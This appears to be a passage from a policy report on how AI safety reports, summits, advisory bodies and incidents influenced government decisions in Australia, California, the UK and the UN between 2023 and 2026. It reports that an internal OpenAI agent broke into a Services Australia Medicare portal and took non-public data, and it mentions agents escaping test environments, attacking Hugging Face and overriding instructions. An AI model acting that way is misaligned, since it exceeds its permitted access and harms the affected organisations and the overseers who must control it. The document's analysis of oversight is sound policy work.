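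Singapore also had its own interests. Both editions of the consensus describe safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence" and to leave "maximal space for innovation", which suits a trading city that wants to adopt AI quickly. Both also exclude research on AI policy. There was good reason for this, since engineers from rival countries can agree on how to test a model far more easily than on who should be allowed to sell it, but the restriction also favours participants with laboratories.

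Industry played a larger part in 2026. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four AI companies founded in 2023, had been an ordinary contributor in 2025 and now joined the 14-member steering committee. Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed, and developers supplied information for a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. That report covers practical matters, such as how much access to give an agent and how to stop it, and would have been hard to write without companies that run agents every day.

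The 2026 edition nevertheless added subjects that do not particularly benefit industry, including suicides that involved chatbots and sexual images made without consent. On child sexual abuse material, Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore text that the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are common standards and adoption. Governments can define this risk without developers, but they need developers to install the safeguards.

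Canada has a language-model company, Cohere, but none of the leading frontier developers. The country has contributed to official risk assessment mainly through people, above all Bengio and his colleagues at Mila. Canadian legislators have also learned about developers from a former employee, Steven Adler, who told a House of Commons committee that he had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, until the end of 2024, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Former staff can explain how a company makes decisions and which questions to ask, but their knowledge goes out of date. Etienne Brisson, the witness before Adler, cited figures on hospitalisations and deaths among chatbot users that he said were OpenAI's, so the committee was relying partly on the company's count even for a present harm.

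### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 closely resembled the hypothetical case of the accounting agent that copied files from another company's server. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which had fewer safeguards than the models the company sells, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get private data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

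Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in, which they found while reviewing billions of agent runs.
- At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September, agency staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
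- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness in the portal existed.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it was sent.

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, before the public knew of the breach. On 6 October the committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information.

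Kwon also agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is the clearest evidence in the case that a government can depend on a developer for its knowledge of a risk. The breach happened on an Australian government server, so the government was in principle well placed to detect it, but an investigation started only after OpenAI's email.

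After that message, Australian staff confirmed the weakness in the portal with their own tests, and they could examine their own server. But nobody on the committee could test Kwon's statement that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. OpenAI had already notified over 100 organisations worldwide and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, using its own AI models and around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. A committee secretariat could not repeat that search even if OpenAI handed over every file.

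Anthropic's evidence had the same limitation. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He may well be right, but the committee had only the company's word for how thorough the search was, and the company's agents had broken into other organisations.

The companies had less control over how the incident was interpreted. OpenAI used the term "misalignment", which refers to AI systems taking actions their users did not intend, and Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". He suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which treats the incident as a security problem and leaves part of the work of prevention to the victim. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, relied on OpenAI for most of the facts, but she needed no technical help to judge the incident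 "utterly unacceptable".

### Advisory bodies with and without company leaders

Officials who appoint an advisory body can decide directly how close it should be to developers. Four recent bodies made different choices.

| Body | Place of developers | Rule on members' interests | Power to obtain company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–24 | Executives from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the members | Members served in a personal capacity | None |
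| US homeland security board, 2024 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company | Executives sat as leaders of their companies | None |
| UN scientific panel, since 2026 | No seats set aside for companies | Personal capacity; members disclose conflicts | None |
| EU AI Act scientific panel, since 2026 | Excluded | Experts must be independent of AI providers | Through the European Commission |

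The UN Secretary-General appointed the 39-member High-level Advisory Body in October 2023. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was one of its two co-chairs. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were members, but so was Abeba Birhane, who later led the study of regulatory capture. Members who serve in a personal capacity remain employed by their companies, even though they do not speak for them.

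The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. It sorted risks by who or what was vulnerable, from individuals and social groups to economies and the environment, and gave considerable attention to countries with little say over AI. Loss of control was not its main theme. Its recommendations included the international scientific panel that the General Assembly later created.

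That panel's rules are stricter, but they still allow company employees to serve. The phrase "independent of any government, institution or company", in The Standard, therefore describes how members are supposed to act and does not guarantee that they have no industry ties. Still, a university scientist and a journalist lead the panel, whereas a Google executive co-led the earlier body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has less company leadership than its predecessor but puts more emphasis on catastrophe. Both bodies cover inequality and human rights, but the panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with capabilities. Bengio, its co-chair, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. This counts against the idea that official concern about catastrophe depends on executives taking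 part. It is only one comparison, though, and the panel had nearly two more years of evidence and a co-chair who has long worried about losing control of AI.

The American board was much closer to industry. The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 with 22 members, 13 of them chief executives. The others included civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, who chaired the board, deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

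In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. It named three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design or installation. The department had used almost the same categories in guidelines published in April, before the board first met. The executives may have influenced how the framework divided responsibilities between developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators, but officials had already defined the risks. The board provides little further evidence because the incoming Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

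The European Union has gone furthest in separating advice from industry. The AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November, when they discussed cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The EU's code of practice, which developers helped to discuss, has a similar list, so excluding companies has not yet produced a very different set of subjects. The lists overlap partly because the panel's role under the Act includes warning of systemic risks from general-purpose models.

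### Research that everyone cites

Leaving developers off a committee may achieve little if its members draw on the developers' papers. The planning committee for the 2025 Singapore text, for example, had no company employees, but Song and colleagues say they drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Dependence on developers is greater for claims about dangerous abilities. The 2026 edition warns that "high" risks of biological misuse are no longer ruled out, because several developers report that they could not exclude them in their own evaluations. It also relies on Anthropic's account of how attackers used its model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025. A university committee that repeats these findings has checked whether they are plausible, but it has not reproduced them. If a developer defines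 "high" risk in its own policy and tests for it with its own methods, the committee has also adopted part of that developer's framing.

However, citing a company's research does not always mean depending on the company. Researchers can test a published claim on an openly released model, and they can accept a company's data while rejecting its remedy. Developers also sometimes disclose findings that hurt them. OpenAI told Australia that its agent had broken into a government website, though it had little to gain commercially from doing so. Selective publication is a harder problem, because a committee can cite only what companies decide to publish. A committee can correct a weak argument in a company paper more easily than it can account for a test result the company withheld.

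### Safety institutes and powers to demand information

A government can reduce this dependence by employing people who test models and by requiring companies to answer questions. Australia has begun to do the first. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says its AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI, share what it learns and advise regulators on whether companies obey the law. Australia also had a nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, on the advisory panel of the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025)). Zhu's place gave the country a say in an assessment of general risks, but Services Australia could not have learned about a particular break-in that way.

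Regulators can use legal powers to obtain facts that developers have not published. After a special meeting on 9 October, the EU's scientific panel contributed questions to requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that answers a formal request with false or incomplete information. A company that leaves something out therefore risks a fine as well as the embarrassment that Kwon risked in Sydney.

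The panel's experts were independent, but they knew to ask about breakouts because the companies had disclosed some. A power to demand information is most useful to officials who already suspect something. Even when officials request information, the company still searches its own files, as Australia found.

Australia plans to require companies to report incidents and to create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties. On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, accepted all the recommendations of a rapid government review of the OpenAI breach. Companies could previously decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government still intends to work with developers. Marles said that engaging with frontier companies was one of the review's central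 recommendations, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The parliamentary committee proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such evaluators could see failed tests and early warnings that the developer never publishes. But they would depend on the company for access and daily cooperation, and might come to share its outlook, as regulators who work inside banks sometimes do.

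The committee also recommended barring regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. A company that fears a fine has a reason to describe an accident vaguely, so this protection should produce fuller reports. But a developer could then admit to a serious failure and face no penalty unless the regulator found its own evidence, which is the hardest task for outsiders.

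What Australia can require by itself depends on where companies train their models. In October the committee wanted companies that train frontier models in the country to give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to new models (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). This condition would not cover companies that train elsewhere, and the final report suggested that they could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. A country with no frontier developer would then rely on another government's testers, who may not share its priorities but, unlike the developer, do not sell the model.

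Mandatory reporting alone would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took four weeks to send its email after recording the breach, and a legal deadline could have removed most of that delay. But almost eight weeks had passed between the break-in and OpenAI's recording of it, and OpenAI says it did not know about the breach during that time. A duty to report would not have helped until somebody looked at the logs. To shorten the first delay, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they run, and have someone able to check that they do.

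## Whether reports and summits change what governments do

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government promised binding rules for frontier developers. The parliamentary committee studying the subject published its final report, with 46 recommendations, too late to influence that promise. But the government said its plan aligned with early advice the committee had sent the prime minister on 12 October, according to Piper Alderman. Ministers were also reacting to OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, so it is hard to say how much the committee's advice mattered.

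A report or meeting could matter in four main ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- It could lead a government to found an institution. A new body should then open soon afterwards, with staff and a budget, and there should be no sign that the government had planned it anyway.
- It could supply wording for a law. The same language should appear in the report and the law, but not in earlier versions of the bill.
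- It could set a deadline for companies. Those that accepted the deadline should act shortly before it, and those that did not should act less.
- It could change what officials worry about. This is the hardest effect to show, because the best evidence is private papers or an official who admits to having changed their mind.

A government's citation of a report is, on its own, weak evidence that the report changed what the government did. Ministers can quote a report to support something they have already decided, much as American agencies cite public comments without changing a rule.

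### California's vetoed bill and the experts who followed it

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

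That month he also asked three experts to help the state find another approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). None of its authors listed a frontier developer as an affiliation.

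Although academics wrote the report, the group was not neutral about the bill or free of commercial interests. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto and ran an AI start-up, World Labs. The draft's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders check it. In support, they cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them in public. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

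The California Report on Frontier AI Policy built its account of the risks directly on the first International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley Park summit. It also quoted the Bletchley declaration in support of rules proportionate to risk. The summit thus reached Californian policy indirectly, through academics who used its documents. The report left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, which its authors understood to be outside the governor's request.

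### Sixty responses and what changed

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 with an online form for comments and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a much more even balance than in the American consultation on open models.

Respondents disagreed about how to decide which developers a law should cover. Some considered a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, useful and necessary. Others wanted the group to reject such thresholds more firmly, because the figure is a poor guide to risk. In the final version the authors strengthened their criticism of relying on compute alone. They also made several other changes:

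- They stressed that a reporting system for AI incidents should start with a narrow definition, so that serious cases do not get lost among trivial ones.
- They discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.
- They acknowledged that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech.
- They explained more fully how state rules would fit with federal ones.

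The group attributed these changes to further review, the feedback and the pace of AI development, without saying which factor led to which change. Some changes clearly came from new evidence. The final report described growing evidence that models might help novices with biological weapons, and cited the safeguards Anthropic had added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months after the draft. The group summarised comments without naming who sent them, in line with the privacy terms of its form. Some respondents published their own submissions, but outsiders generally cannot match a change to the organisation that wanted it.

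The proposal for incident reporting drew on earlier advice from the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and some of the same people wrote both. A legislator who read both was therefore not hearing from two independent groups, though this overlap does not weaken the proposal.

### What reached SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The version of the bill at the end of February would have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final California report, Wiener added requirements for companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

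| Recommendation in the California report | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model |
| They should also disclose how they acquire data and what effects their models have after release | No general duty |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees whose work concerns serious safety risks, but not contractors |
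| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | A company must say how far it used outside evaluators, but need not use any; evaluators get no new protection |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical incident; members of the public may also report |
| Thresholds should not depend on compute alone or on generic measures of company size | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

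SB 53 is good evidence that a report can supply wording for a law. In its opening findings, the legislature credits the working group by name and repeats the group's first principle almost word for word. The timing is consistent with this too, since Wiener added the main transparency duties after the report came out.

It is less clear that the report supplied the ideas in SB 53, because Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had already included safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Outside verification was one of the report's central recommendations, but the legislature removed a requirement for annual audits, starting in 2030, from SB 53 before the final vote.

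The report's larger effect was probably on the governor. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and signing SB 53, from the same senator, was easier because it was based on advice he had requested. But SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it, so he might have signed a similar bill without any report.

The law's revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with the report's reasoning. It exempts small companies from most of the heavier duties, although the report had warned that such companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

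SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly, as the report had advised, and would probably have missed the break-in at the Medicare portal. The law generally counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. An agent that deceives its developer to escape controls can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied data from a government website without hurting anyone would not clearly meet either test. The report also recommended regular reviews of the criteria, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason to hold one.

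### The institutes that followed Bletchley

The safety institutes are the clearest institutional result of the summits. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had followed by the end of 2024. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

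The British institute would probably have existed without the summit, because it grew out of a taskforce the government had set up months earlier. The summit mattered more for the other countries. Domestic politics alone does not easily explain why several governments with different economies and ruling parties created the same kind of body within about a year.

Founding an institute did not guarantee that it could do its job. In May 2024, according to Wired-Gov, a British parliamentary committee raised concern at suggestions that the new institute could not get access to some developers' models for testing before release. The institute had no legal power to require access, though Rowe points out in *MPs on AI* that refusing it would go against what companies had agreed at Bletchley.

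The institutes have also grown unequally. The American one, which has been renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that might soon build their successors without human involvement. He read parts of the letter to MPs, including its conclusion, which the institute called highly uncertain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

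This is unusually direct evidence that an institution associated with a summit influenced what a head of government said. But the effect took three years, and the institution would have had little to write without staff who had spent that time testing models.

### The promises companies made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. When that summit opened in February 2025, about ten had done so, including xAI, which had published only a draft. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, was among those that had not published one.

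The Seoul summit did not prompt all ten frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had issued theirs before it met. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the two weeks before the Paris summit or as it opened. This timing suggests that the deadline worked. Without it, these companies might have published eventually, but they would have been unlikely to do so at nearly the same time.

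However, a company could meet the deadline with a weak document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

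| Part of a framework | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice found on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibility | 20% | 75% |

The right-hand column is the more useful test, because AI companies haven't had decades of accidents to learn from, as airlines have. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. The gap is largest for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

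Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies had left themselves room to avoid difficult decisions. Framework passages on pausing development often used phrases such as "may consider". Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company could score well with a detailed framework that its engineers ignore, or poorly with a vague one despite being cautious. The researchers chose and weighted the criteria and accept that scoring involved judgement. Still, their main complaint does not depend on the exact scores, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise worded this loosely.

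The wording of companies' safety frameworks matters more now that both the European code of practice and SB 53 call for them. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that promises to stop training at a stated level of danger could therefore be fined for continuing, while one that promises only to consider stopping runs much less risk of a fine. The Seoul summit gave legislators something to build on, but the laws will do little about vague promises unless they also set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, as the European code tries to do.

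### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations gave its scientific panel a more direct route to governments. The resolution that created the panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first session in Geneva in July 2026 and a second in New York in 2027. The panel presents its findings at the dialogue for governments, companies and others to discuss, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion.

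As designed, the dialogue can put evidence about loss of control or sexualised deepfakes before ministers who might never read the panel's report, but it cannot order a government to do anything. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, so delegates had very little time to study it or get instructions from their governments. The first meeting was better suited to publicising the panel's work than to negotiating over it.

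A sign of the panel's influence would be a later government decision that follows one of its findings and that the government had not already planned. The New York session will be a fairer test because governments will have had about a year to read the first report.

### The British committee's report

On 13 October 2026 MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. They then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

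The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI cited the company's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns as proof that it took safety seriously. The decision also illustrated the committee's concern, because OpenAI had made it alone. The hearings showed that companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former staff also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet.

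The committee published its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), as HC 689 on 18 November. It found ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Ministers have not defined unacceptable harms or levels of risk.
2. Officials have no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
4. Developers face too few controls on training and on the use of models inside the company.
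5. They do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt a release.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models that developers cannot recall once people have copied them.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, with technical advice from the institute. The committee also wanted the government to publish within three months its aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It insisted that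 international talks must not delay rules at home.

The report's main argument for regulation, reflected in its title, is that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. The committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The British government had used much the same argument before Bletchley, but MPs now went further and concluded from it that a regulator would help growth.

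The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply was not due until January 2027. Its position before the report was cautious. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, promised in a letter to Byrne on 23 September to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not name any specific ones.

Burnham went further on 30 November, twelve days after the committee reported. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it:

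- People should keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles resemble the committee's proposals. But the committee wanted legal duties and a regulator to enforce them, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. His plan also put international agreement first, which the committee had warned against.

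### Whether the incidents of 2026 mattered more

Burnham had another reason to act that week because a cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack showed the attackers had used AI tools. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

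Many people would therefore say that incidents moved governments in 2026 and reports merely accompanied them. Comparing the dates gives this explanation some support.

| Government decision | Report or meeting before it | Incident before it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States announce safety institutes, around November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | No known break-in by an AI agent |
| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | California report, June | No known break-in by an AI agent |
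| Australia promises binding rules, 10 November 2026 | Parliamentary committee's letter, 12 October | Medicare break-in, which officials learned of in September |
| Burnham announces the cabinet committee and his G20 plan, 30 November 2026 | HC 689, 18 November; the institute's letter, the weekend before | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July; attack on the benefits department, the week before |

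The first two decisions show that governments can act without a dramatic incident, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many people by 2023. The later two are harder to interpret because a report and an incident came close together. In the Australian case, an AI agent had broken in by itself, but British investigators had not yet established who was behind the attack on the benefits department.

The incidents also partly prompted the reports, so it makes little sense to count an incident and a report about it as separate pressures on a minister. The business committee wrote that recent incidents, in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems, had damaged trust in AI. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called for immediate action, drawing most of its examples from present harms such as deepfakes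 and the profiling of prisoners. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the July incident at OpenAI also featured in this discussion, as evidence that AI systems can override instructions.

However, British ministers did not rush to act after the July attack, and three months later their officials still had no settled plan. The Australian government promised legislation about two months after it learned that an agent had entered its own Medicare portal. Burnham made his announcement within days of the attack on a British department. Governments may respond much more to an incident that disrupts their own services than to one at an American company, although two cases are too few to be sure.

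The incidents probably explain the timing of governments' decisions better than their content. After the Medicare break-in, Australia could have spent more on website security, as OpenAI's representative suggested, or sued the company. It chose incident reporting and independent evaluation, which researchers and committees had recommended for years. The California report had proposed both in 2025. The British and American governments knew the same facts about the July attack, but Burnham sought an international agreement and Trump dismissed the need for one.

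A well-placed adviser may influence ministers at least as much as a document does. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He credited Narayan with raising colleagues' understanding of the subject far beyond what it had been a few months before. An admission like this is better evidence of a changed mind than a speech that praises a report.

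Comparing many governments might be a way round these difficulties. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), as cited by Migineishvili and colleagues, found that American states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI. One possible explanation is that the committees' work led to the laws.

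But the same states may have had other reasons to set up committees and pass laws. Parinandi and colleagues also found that Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support consumer-protection bills on AI, and that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation rose. In *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in*, an interview with Parinandi, Grossmann describes institutional capacity as another influence on where such laws appear. A Democratic state with a well-staffed legislature and a healthy economy might set up a committee and pass a law even if legislators never read the committee's report.

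Causation may also run the other way, because legislators who already intend to regulate AI have a reason to appoint a committee first. California's working group came before SB 53, but the legislature had passed a stricter bill before the group existed. A researcher who recorded only that California had an expert group in 2024 and a law in 2025 would miss this and count the law as a success for the group.

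A better study would follow each state before and after it set up a committee and compare it with states that have similar politics, wealth and legislative staff. It would also compare successive drafts of each bill with the committee's report. In California, those drafts show that legislators added the disclosure duties after the experts reported and dropped the audits despite the experts' advice.
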